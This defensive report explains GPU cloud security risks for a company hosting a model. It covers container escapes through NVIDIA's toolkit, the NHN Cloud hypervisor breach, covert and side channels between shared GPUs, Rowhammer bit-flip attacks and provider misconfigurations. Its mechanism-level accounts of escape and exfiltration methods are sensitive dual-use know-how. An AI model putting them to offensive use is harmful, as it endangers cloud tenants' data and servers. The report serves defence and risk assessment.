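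Other parts of the server can be easier to fake. In 2024, a US court sentenced a Florida dealer for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, some of which reached the US military. According to prosecutors, counterfeiters in China had modified older devices to look like newer ones and added components to bypass Cisco's authenticity checks. Checking only the GPUs would not reveal a counterfeit network card or switch.

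### What records can show about a part

A component list, or bill of materials, records the hardware or software inside a product and who supplied it. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw. A provider whose list covers firmware could have searched for MegaRAC in March 2025 and for EDK II in October 2026, found the affected servers the same day, and started asking their makers for updates. Without one, it would have had to ask the maker of every server model whether AMI's code was inside.

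The list's accuracy depends on the company that wrote it. A server maker can strengthen it by signing a list of the serial numbers of the parts installed at the factory, which the buyer can compare with the parts that arrive. If the signed list gives network card 5512 and the server reports 8830, someone has replaced the card. This could be a legitimate repair, so the buyer has to ask why. A counterfeit that copies the number 5512 would pass unless the check also requires the card to prove its identity with a private key.

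A buyer can also compare a part's firmware with the maker's reference measurements, though a match doesn't show how the part reached the buyer. NVIDIA publishes these measurements for its GPUs in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest.

| Claim | Best evidence | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The part is genuine | A device certificate, and a signed list from the factory | Someone may have used, stolen or smuggled it |
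| Its firmware is unaltered | Attestation that matches the maker's reference measurements | An attacker may change the program in memory later |
| Its design is honest | Independent review of the design and firmware | A hidden function may escape the reviewers, or the factory may build something else |

A server with AMI's login flaw could have met every condition in the table. Its BMC could have been genuine, run exactly the firmware AMI intended and had no hidden purpose in its design, and an attacker could still have bypassed the login. The insurer therefore also needs to know the firmware version and whether it has known flaws. The provider is best placed to keep that record for every part, because it buys the servers and can require the makers to supply the information before it pays.

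## Escapes from GPU containers: NVIDIAScape and the NHN Cloud breach

A provider that records firmware versions should also record which GPU driver and container software each server runs. Flaws in that software can let a program break out of its container and take over the server, even if every chip is genuine and has the right firmware.

Suppose the insurer has finished training and no longer needs eight GPUs. To let its claims staff query the model, it rents one GPU from a service that runs many customers' containers on the same servers. Other customers use the other seven GPUs in its server. The insurer doesn't know who they are, and an attacker could become one of them by opening an account.

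### Why a GPU makes a container easier to escape

A customer supplies a container as an image, a file with the program and everything it needs to run. For an ordinary container, the provider's software unpacks the image, gives the program its own view of files and running processes, limits its memory and processor time, and starts it. The program does not need to use the server's hardware directly.

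For a program in a container to use a GPU, the host (the machine that runs the containers) has to make the GPU visible inside the container and supply libraries that match the host's GPU driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit does this. According to the cloud security company Wiz, the toolkit adds a step to the container's start-up in which a helper program attaches the GPU and its libraries.

The helper runs outside the container with administrator rights on the host, but it has to work with customer-supplied files before all of the container's restrictions apply. If those files can make the helper do something unintended, it does so with administrator rights on the host.

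Once the container is running, the GPU driver is another escape route, because it runs inside the kernel that all the host's containers share. A container must send commands to the driver to use the GPU. The security company Quarkslab examined the open-source version of NVIDIA's Linux driver and found that most of its command interfaces accept requests from programs without administrator rights. Quarkslab used two bugs there to read and write kernel memory. It ran the attack from an ordinary program on the same machine, but a container with a GPU can reach many of the same interfaces. A program that can write to kernel memory can remove its own container's restrictions.

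### The 2024 flaw and its incomplete repair

Wiz had noticed that AI services often ran customers' models as containers on shared machines, and it originally wanted to know whether customers who share a GPU could access each other's models, prompts or data. The researchers put that question aside when they saw how much of the toolkit an attacker could reach.

On 1 September 2024, they reported CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* gives its severity as 9 out of 10 and classes it as a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error. A program with this error checks something and acts on it later, so an attacker can change it in between. For example, a claims system might check that a payment goes to the policyholder's account, then read the account number again when it sends the money. Someone who changed the number to their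 own between the two steps would receive the payment.

The toolkit's helper looked up certain library files in the customer's image, then attached them one at a time. A malicious image could rearrange its files during this process so that the helper attached the host's entire file system to the container. This gave the attacker read-only access to the host's files, but these included a socket that programs use to send commands to the container software, and it still accepted commands. The attacker could use it to start a new container with full control of the host.

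Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants, putting even customers on other servers at risk.

NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of the toolkit on 26 September, 25 days after the report. Its security team then discovered that the patch was incomplete. NVIDIA fixed the remaining weakness, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4. A provider that installed only the first patch would still have been vulnerable.

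### NVIDIAScape

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a second escape through the same toolkit. The researchers submitted it on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later.

This flaw was simpler. An image can contain settings for the program inside it, such as which language to use. The toolkit's helper also received these settings, although it runs outside the container with administrator rights. On Linux, some settings control which extra code a program loads when it starts, so a malicious image could include its own code and a setting that made the helper load it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) classes the error as an "untrusted search path", meaning a program looks for code in a place an attacker can control.

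On the insurer's service, another customer could upload such an image and wait for the provider to start it. The attacker's code would run as the host's administrator before the container finished starting. It could then copy the insurer's model weights from the host and read the prompts its claims staff enter.

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), from the security team of France's research network, reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin. The table combines the bulletin with Wiz's accounts. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster.

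| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the helper did wrong | Checked a file's location, then used it after it had changed | Accepted settings from the customer's image |
| Severity | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Vulnerable toolkit versions | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 1.17.7 |
| Repaired toolkit version | 1.16.2 in part, 1.17.4 in full | 1.17.8 |
| Vulnerable GPU Operator versions | Up to 24.6.1 | Up to 25.3.0 |
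| First patched GPU Operator version | 24.6.2 | 25.3.1 |
| From report to first patch | 25 days | 59 days |

Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable too, but NVIDIA names it as the repaired version.

Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the start-up step that contained the flaw. A firewall would not have helped, because the attack arrives inside an image that the provider runs. The insurer could also introduce the attack by downloading someone else's image, even if it had the server to itself.

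The Container Device Interface, an alternative way of attaching GPUs, had avoided the 2024 flaw. Some versions of the toolkit were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape even with this interface, so providers that had switched to it for safety still had to update.

CISA recorded no known exploitation on 18 July 2025, but that was only three days after NVIDIA's bulletin, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later. Wiz had already used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

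### Providers that were still vulnerable in 2026

Nanos and colleagues tested for NVIDIAScape during SemiAnalysis's audit of GPU clouds, which ran from April to July 2026. Their test image contained a harmless library that recorded whether the helper had loaded it, and with what rights. At several providers, the test escaped its container and gained administrator rights on the host, although NVIDIA had released a fix at least eight months earlier.

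The host in those cases was a virtual machine, so the test gave control of that virtual machine but not of the physical server. Such an escape exposes nobody else's data if all the containers in the virtual machine belong to the attacker, but if the provider has put several customers' containers there, it exposes the data of all those customers.

Nanos and colleagues did not try to break out of the virtual machines at this point, so the test doesn't show that the machines would have withstood an attack. The same audit reports breakouts from virtual machines on shared servers.

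NVIDIA's software can weaken this second barrier. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33220, a flaw in the program that divides a GPU among virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine could use it to take over the hypervisor. A provider that assigns whole GPUs to virtual machines doesn't need this program, which is a security reason to assign a whole GPU even when a customer needs only half.

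### The NHN Cloud breach

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud companies, announced that an attacker had broken into containers and hypervisors through flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver. The break-in was at the National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which NHN Cloud runs. The centre has operated since October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). In August, NHN Cloud had added NVIDIA B300 GPUs there, the same model that the insurer rented for training.

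NHN Cloud dates the first attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used the driver to get into a container environment, then compromised the hypervisor layer. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that some hypervisors contained malicious code and that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses.

It is not clear how the attacker first reached the driver, which normally accepts commands only from programs already running on the machine. The attacker could have used a customer's account. But 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) describes an outside attacker and an internal container environment, so the containers may have been NHN Cloud's own.

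An intruder in the hypervisor can read the memory of customers who do not use confidential computing. Reports of the breach do not mention whether any affected customers were using it.

ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists NHN Cloud's response. The company blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the servers used in the attack, and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. It also shut off the programming interface of a compromised management tool, so the attacker had evidently reached more than the hypervisors. The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and restored access to its interfaces in all regions on 7 December.

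#### What is still unknown

As of 8 December, NHN Cloud had not disclosed which driver flaws the attacker used. NVIDIA had published five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, most of which could let an attacker run code and gain more privileges. If the attacker used one of those, it had been public for 60 days before the first attempt. If the flaw was new, NHN Cloud had no patch to install, and the question is whether its other barriers should have contained the attacker.

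NHN Cloud was also still working out when the attacker got in. 29 November is only the date of the first attempt it found.

It is also not known whether any data was taken. NHN Cloud has not confirmed a leak of personal information, although ThreatRoundup reports that it is sending data-leak notices to affected customers. The headline of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) goes further and includes the company's claim of "no data stolen". The evidence in the other reports doesn't support such a firm statement. The traffic to outside addresses could have been malware receiving instructions or customers' files being sent out. AI data centres also hold more than personal information, so a customer could lose its model weights without any personal details leaking.

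NHN Cloud published two of the attacker's addresses so that customers could search their logs. ThreatRoundup advises anyone who finds a match to treat the passwords and keys on that machine as stolen. Customers whose virtual machines ran on a compromised hypervisor should replace their passwords and keys even without a match, because reading memory from the hypervisor leaves no trace in the customer's logs.

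### Four barriers and what they cost

After both toolkit flaws, Wiz advised providers to "assume a vulnerability" in the container and add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A provider has roughly four choices.

An ordinary container is the cheapest and weakest form of isolation. A hardened container adds a filter between the program and the host's kernel. The best-known one, Google's gVisor, handles most of a program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. This helps against many kernel flaws, but gVisor still relies on NVIDIA's toolkit and the host's GPU driver. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 flaw also affected gVisor, although the last step of the attack, taking over the host, had to be adapted for some versions of Linux.

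A light virtual machine is a small virtual machine that the provider starts for a single customer's container. It has its own kernel and GPU driver, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in either gains control only of their own virtual machine. A dedicated server runs no other customer's programs.

| Barrier | What an attacker must still break to reach another customer | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
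| Container | The toolkit, the GPU driver or another part of the shared kernel | Very little |
| Hardened container | The toolkit, the driver functions that the filter lets through, or the filter and then the kernel | Some slowdown, and some programs don't work |
| Light virtual machine | The hypervisor or the virtual hardware it provides | Memory for a second operating system, a slower start, and less freedom to share a GPU |
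| Dedicated server | The provider's network, storage or control plane, or firmware that the next customer will inherit | Unused GPUs |

The last cost is by far the largest. If eight customers each need one GPU, one eight-GPU server is enough with any of the first three barriers, at about $270,000 in 2024 prices. Giving each customer a dedicated server would require eight machines costing about $2.2 million, with 56 of their 64 GPUs idle.

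A virtual machine helps because an attacker usually needs two flaws at once. Suppose a provider's toolkit has an unpatched escape on 60 days of the year and its hypervisor has one on 10 days. If the timing of the two is unrelated, the expected overlap is:

365 × (60 ÷ 365) × (10 ÷ 365) = about 1.6 days a year

The real figure is probably higher, because a provider that is slow to update its toolkit is likely to be slow to update its hypervisor too, and the two periods will tend to overlap. The calculation also fails if NVIDIA's driver runs both inside the virtual machine and beneath it, because one bug might then let an attacker through both barriers.

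For the insurer, a light virtual machine with a whole GPU is a sensible minimum. A container alone is too weak to protect medical letters, and a dedicated server would leave the insurer paying for seven GPUs it doesn't use. Having the whole GPU also matters because information can leak between customers who share one, even if neither escapes its container or virtual machine.

### Who had to patch, and how long it took

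Only NVIDIA could correct the toolkit, and its patches reached users at very different speeds. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23267* lists updates for a less severe flaw that researchers at Huawei Cloud found and NVIDIA fixed in the same release as NVIDIAScape. Amazon had an update for its version of Linux on 17 July 2025, two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. The updates listed for Fedora, another version of Linux, are dated 12 and 24 August, and the one for SUSE is dated 25 November, 133 days after the bulletin. Operators could avoid these delays by installing the toolkit directly from NVIDIA.

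GPU clouds had the longest delays. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the providers they tested followed security bulletins automatically. Most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Even monthly updates would have fixed NVIDIAScape by the end of August 2025, so the providers that failed the test in 2026 had missed many chances to fix it.

Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which tells members about flaws before publication so that they can prepare updates.

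The driver is harder to update than the toolkit. A provider can install a new toolkit while containers are running, and the next container will start with the corrected helper. Replacing the driver means stopping every job that uses the server's GPUs, so a provider has to move its customers' jobs or interrupt them.

If the insurer runs containers on its own virtual machine, it has to update both the toolkit and the driver. On a managed container service, it relies on the provider to update them. The insurer can usually see the driver's version from inside its container but not the toolkit's, so it should ask the provider for the toolkit's version and whether each customer gets a separate virtual machine.

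NHN Cloud was responsible for the drivers on its own hosts. Until it names the flaws, outsiders can't tell whether it was late to install a patch or NVIDIA had not yet written one.

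## Leakage and memory corruption on a shared GPU

The insurer's claims staff may keep one GPU busy for only part of the day, so a provider might offer a discount for sharing it with another customer. The two customers would then use some of the same circuits, and one might exploit this to learn about the other's work or damage the other's model.

### Three ways to share a GPU

With time slicing, programs take short turns using the whole processor, while the data of all the programs stays in GPU memory. Page tables, which list the memory each program may use, prevent programs from accessing each other's data.

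NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. Noor and colleagues list it with MIG as a way to divide accelerators. Each program has its own page tables, and the operator can limit its share of the arithmetic units, but all the programs compete for the same caches and memory.

MIG gives each customer a fixed set of arithmetic units and its own part of the cache and memory. It separates customers better than time slicing or MPS, but NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't support it.

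| Method | What each customer gets | What stays common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time slicing | Turns on the whole processor | Caches, memory chips and driver |
| MPS | Continuous use, perhaps with a limit on arithmetic units | Caches, memory chips and driver |
| MIG | Its own arithmetic units, cache and memory | Some address and counting circuits, the link to the server's processor, and often the driver |

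Some early attacks read data that another program had left behind. In 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, but not NVIDIA. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast work area, before the next program used it. That program could read what a language model had left there and reconstruct the model's answers. Clearing the memory between programs fixes this kind of flaw, but it doesn't stop an attacker who infers information from timing without reading the victim's data.

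### PAGE404

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh found in *PAGE404* (October 2026) that one MIG partition on NVIDIA's GH200 can learn about another through timing. The GH200 combines a 72-core Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. Its GPU can read the processor's memory directly, which helps when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory.

The GPU reads its own memory faster than the processor's, so the hardware tries to move heavily used data into GPU memory. It counts the GPU's reads of each 2 MB region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last. A program can tell that its page has moved because reading it becomes faster.

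The GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight groups of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. If every counter in a group is in use and another region needs one, the hardware takes one from a region that has used it little or not recently. That region's count then restarts from zero.

Two cooperating programs in different partitions can use this to send a message:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, then waits.
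2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own pages to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If its page moves, the bit is 0. If the page stays where it was, the bit is 1.

Neither program reads the other's memory or needs administrator rights. The researchers sent 8,500 bits per second this way, with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

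#### The driver that all partitions share

Separate counters would not close every channel, because customers' containers on a GH200 share one GPU driver. The driver handles requests in order, so one customer's page waits while the driver deals with another customer's memory. On a quiet machine, a program can make about 20 to 30 more reads before its page moves, and the number rises when the driver is busy.

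A sender that deliberately kept the driver busy reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but the method worked in only about half the attempts. The delays are more useful for spying on a victim who isn't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the delays while known programs ran, trained ordinary machine-learning classifiers on the recordings, and then tried to identify programs from new recordings.

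| What the spy watched | What it tried to learn | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counters | Which of 10 small GPU programs was running | 94% correct |
| Driver delays | Which of 25 GPU sample programs was running | About 94% correct |
| Driver delays | Which of 20 language models was running | 94% correct |
| Driver delays | Which of 25 processor benchmarks was running, with no use of the GPU | 89% correct |
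| Driver delays | How many tokens a model had read and written | Wrong by 4.6 tokens on average |

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers had to modify the 10 small programs to use the processor's memory, because the counters track nothing else. The test of text length used 20 prompts and one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which handled one request at a time. Each prompt and its answer totalled between 23 and 146 tokens. A busy service processes many requests at once, which would make it harder to see where one answer ends.

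The language-model test did partly carry over to another cloud. A classifier trained on data from a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, identified 72% of the models on a GH200 rented from Lambda, compared with 5% for guessing. A neighbour of the insurer might therefore discover which open-weight model the insurer uses. The neighbour could then prepare prompts that exploit that model's known weaknesses, but would not learn what any claim letter said.

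#### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, which connects the processor and GPU. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require attacker and victim to share that link. They add that tenants on servers with several GH200s could still delay one another through the driver.

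NVIDIA's point about the side channels is fair, since none of them exposed any prompt text. But "coarse-grained" is a poor description of a covert channel that can carry any data the sender chooses at 8,500 bits per second. The researchers also outline a finer side channel. Two customers' pages can lie in the same 2 MB region and share a counter. A spy could check how many more reads its own page needs before it moves, and use that to estimate, to within 5%, how often the victim had read the other page.

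NVIDIA advertises MIG's isolation as complete and enforced by hardware, which gives a provider good reason to think it can put unrelated customers in different partitions of the same GPU. The argument about untrusted tenants is therefore unconvincing unless providers rent each GH200 to a single customer.

PAGE404 is one of several findings about MIG. A 2023 paper showed that the partitions share a cache of address translations. *Behind Bars*, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, found that information can pass between MIG's cache partitions when programs use memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait for its earlier memory operations. Another 2026 paper, *MIGraine*, reports leakage through page faults even when each partition belongs to a virtual GPU with its own driver. A provider that fixed the GH200's counters would still have these other channels to consider.

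### How much could leave

How useful a covert channel is to a thief with a malicious library in the insurer's container depends on how much it can carry. Errors reduce that amount, because the sender has to add extra bits to correct them. The standard formula is:

capacity = rate × (1 − H(error))

H is the binary entropy, which measures how unsure the receiver is about each bit. It is 0 if there are no errors and 1 if half the bits are wrong:

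H(e) = −e × log₂(e) − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

For an error rate of 1.5%, H is 0.091 + 0.021 = 0.112, so the capacity is 8,500 × 0.888, or about 7,500 bits per second.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 0.03 seconds |
| One claim letter | 5 KB | 5 seconds |
| All 200,000 letters | 1 GB | 12 days |
| A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each | 140 GB | 4.7 years |

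The times are approximate because the formula assumes that errors only flip bits, while the researchers' error rate also includes missing and extra bits. The formula also assumes the best possible error correction, so a real thief would be slower.

A lab doesn't need to worry much about its weights leaking directly through this channel, but its keys are a more serious problem. If an accomplice has already copied an encrypted file of the weights from storage, the thief needs only the 256-bit key to open it, and the channel can carry that key in a fraction of a second. During a one-week rental, the channel could also carry more than half of the insurer's letters, or a larger share if the thief compressed the text first.

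### A leak between separate GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share its caches or counters with anyone, but GPUs in the same server can still share the server's ordinary memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes using that memory to observe one GPU from another.

When a GPU writes to the server's memory, the IOMMU translates the address and checks that the GPU may use it. The IOMMU caches recent translations and looks up the rest in tables, which are also in the server's memory. A GPU that writes to many different pages therefore causes many lookups, which slow down other GPUs that use the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly reads its own data and times each read.

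Song and colleagues kept the victim's traffic at 4 GB per second and changed only how widely the victim spread its writes. Writes to a small region of memory had almost no effect on the attacker's reads, while writes across a large region slowed them by about 80 nanoseconds. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned off the IOMMU's address translation and returned when they turned it back on. This is good evidence that address-translation lookups cause the delay, although nobody observed the lookups directly.

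Two cooperating programs could send 20 bits per second this way with almost no errors. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds, and sending the insurer's letters would take nearly 13 years.

A spy can also estimate the length of an answer from how long a neighbour's model takes to produce it. In tests with five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99. The spy could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Detecting refusals this way works only for models whose refusals are shorter than their normal answers.

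The attack works in fewer situations than these figures suggest. It needs a victim that steadily writes data to the server's memory, as a model does when it is too large for its GPU. The vLLM serving software with the LMCache cache, a common production set-up, sent its data in short bursts and leaked nothing measurable. The complete attack also failed against about a third of newly started victims because the spy couldn't separate one answer from the next.

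A provider can largely prevent the leak by placing different customers' GPUs on different memory controllers. In a server with two processors, this reduced the victim's effect on the attacker's read times from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. Turning off the IOMMU would also remove the signal, but it would remove a barrier against attackers trying to take over the whole server.

### GPUHammer

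In a Rowhammer attack, a program changes data that it has no permission to write, whereas a neighbour that learns the length of an answer leaves the answer unchanged. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from the next row until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The chip regularly refreshes the charges, so the attacker has to finish before the next refresh.

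Researchers had known about this problem in ordinary memory for over a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a discrete GPU. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The memory renewed its charges every 22 milliseconds, and by running many threads in parallel, they could open rows about 500,000 times in that period. They also read decoy rows to evade the chip's built-in defence, which checks for rows that a program reads unusually often.

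They found just eight bit flips across four banks, or sections, of the memory, but a single flip was enough to ruin a model. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, five bits of each weight store a power of two. If the most important of those bits changes from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 65,536 times as large. A weight of 0.25 would become 16,384 and dominate the calculation.

The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. Single bit flips reduced the models' accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. The results include the fall from 80% to 0.1% that Osborne describes, although TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* gives the lower figure as 1%.

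The attacker and the victim must have data in the same memory bank, which can happen with time slicing. The attacker first finds weak spots in its own memory, then tries to get the victim's data placed there. The attack also assumes that error correction is off. Lin and colleagues note that AWS and Google let customers turn it off on GPUs. Customers have some reason to do so, because error correction takes up memory and can slow the GPU.

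### From one wrong weight to control of the server

Attacks published in 2026 target page tables instead of weights. If a flipped bit changes a page-table entry, the attacker's program may gain access to someone else's memory. It can then change more entries and reach all of the GPU's memory. A GPU can also exchange data with the server's ordinary memory, so the attacker may then be able to take control of the server.

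Two of these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only with the IOMMU off. Off is the default in a computer's start-up settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a third attack that gains control of the server even with the IOMMU on, and concludes that GPU drivers should trust the GPU less.

Error correction stopped all three. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that defeats error correction. Earlier attacks read the decoys as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor reads the damaging rows far more often and exploits the long gaps between the built-in defence's interventions.

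| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Does error correction stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | A ruined model | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the server if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the server | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the server if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the server | No |

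With error correction off, taking over a server with an A6000 took 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method of reading and 1.1 minutes using GPUThor's.

#### Why error correction failed

The A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This byte lets it correct one wrong bit in the block and detect two, but it may mistake three wrong bits for one and change the data to another wrong value. An attacker therefore has to flip at least two bits in the same 16-byte block.

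If flips fall at random, the expected number of pairs in the same block is:

flips × (flips − 1) ÷ (2 × number of blocks)

A 128 MB bank contains about 8.4 million blocks. GPUHammer produced two flips per bank, so the chance that both fell in the same block was about one in 8 million. GPUThor produced 14,311 flips per bank, and the formula gives about 12 pairs in the same block for that number. Lin and colleagues found between 5 and 26 blocks with two flips in each of four banks, an average of 13. Error correction worked well against the early attacks because flips were rare, but GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many, which made pairs common.

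Two wrong bits normally crash the GPU and stop every program on it. With error correction on, the researchers caused about one crash per hour on the A6000. They estimate that a cloud server takes about 18 minutes to recover from each crash, so it would be out of service for 23% of the day. After 18 hours of hammering, the card reported that it qualified for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty rules, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

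An attacker can also take over the server, not just crash the card. After detecting two wrong bits, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for a takeover if the IOMMU is off. Three wrong bits in a block cause no crash, and the researchers used such an error to gain administrator rights on the server even with the IOMMU on. They found only one such error in four memory banks. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. They did this on a single A6000 that the attacker did not share with other users.

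### Which GPUs are at risk

Lin and colleagues found bit flips on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They found none on NVIDIA's A10, L4 and L40, which also use GDDR6 and are common in clouds that serve models. They also found none on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, or the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The largest AI GPUs, including the A100, the H100 and the insurer's B300, also use HBM. The A30 result is reassuring for them but doesn't prove they are safe. The *GPUHammer* paper cites laboratory tests that flipped bits in an older kind of HBM, HBM2, after a row was opened about 20,000 times. A different reading pattern might also work where GPUThor's failed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* raises the possibility that attackers could take over servers with A100s.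 The *GPUThor* paper says only that the A100's error correction would not stop an attacker who caused three wrong bits in a block, and nobody has shown such an attack on an A100.

Newer cards have some further protection. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards that have error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so other users' programs keep running.

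The weaker cards are used in clouds as well as in desktop machines. Lin and colleagues rented their A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that had error correction off and gave them no way to turn it on. The provider's customers therefore could not follow NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer, which is to turn on error correction, even to stop the older attacks that it works against.

### What each party can do

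NVIDIA and the memory makers could remove the Rowhammer weakness only in new hardware, for example with stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program opens each row. NVIDIA's notice on GPUThor has no CVE. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, warns in its summary of the notice that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. NVIDIA recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre cards for sensitive work, and reviewing which customers share a GPU.

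Providers have to apply most of that advice. They can also detect an attack from a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand and includes miscorrected triple errors as ordinary repairs. PAGE404 is harder to detect, because MIG gives each partition its own performance counters and a monitor in one partition can't measure activity in another. To fix it, NVIDIA would have to divide the access counters in the hardware and separate the driver's work for each customer. Until it does, a provider can prevent the attack by renting each GH200 to one customer.

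The insurer can't detect a spy in another partition, but it can rent a whole GPU with HBM. This avoids the MIG channels and all the cards on which researchers have flipped bits. The insurer should still ask whether error correction and the IOMMU are on, because another customer may be using the GPU next to it in the same server. With its fixed test questions, the insurer would quickly detect a model as badly damaged as those in the GPUHammer tests, and it could repair the model by reloading the weights.

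## The 2026 SemiAnalysis audit of 25 GPU clouds

If the insurer rents a whole server, no other customer can use its GPUs. But the server connects to networks, monitoring systems and management software that other customers use, and the provider has to configure all of them correctly. SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU clouds, tested how well providers do this. The problems it found were mostly wrong settings and old software.

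### How the testers worked

Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, starting with the access an ordinary customer has, which the providers gave them. They compared software versions with the minimum versions in the makers' security bulletins, looked for settings known to be unsafe, and interviewed providers and customers about what a customer can't see. They used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, so the audit shows whether providers had applied known fixes but not whether they could withstand a new attack.

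The testers told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and gave each one a 90-day deadline. No deadline expired. When a provider was slow or hostile, the testers also told its customers, prospective customers and investors. Telling them probably sped up repairs, but some outsiders may have learned about a fault before it was fixed.

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake immediately exposes one customer to another. Four of their findings show how this happens.

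### A default partition left on

Many GPU clouds use InfiniBand for the back-end network between their GPU servers. Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters, explains that InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers with many users but a single trusted owner. In a cloud, any customer may have administrator rights on its own servers and may be hostile.

Providers separate customers with partition keys. Every packet carries a 16-bit key. Fifteen bits give the partition number, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Two limited members in the same partition can't communicate, but any other pair in it can. A full member's key is the partition number plus 32,768.

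Suppose the insurer rents several servers in partition 5. They are full members with the key 32,773, so they can exchange data. They also belong to the default partition, number 32,767, which includes every device so that the subnet manager, the program that configures the network, can reach them all. What matters is the kind of membership:

| Membership of the default partition | Key | Whom the insurer's servers can reach there |
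| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | 32,767 | The subnet manager |
| Full | 65,535 | The subnet manager and every other customer's servers |

One provider gave the testers their own partition but left the key 65,535 active. When the testers asked the network for a list of its members, they received 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers' names. A cluster of four servers normally has 32 endpoints. The testers stopped there, without showing that they could read anyone's data. InfiniBand lets one server read another's memory directly, but only with a further key for that memory.

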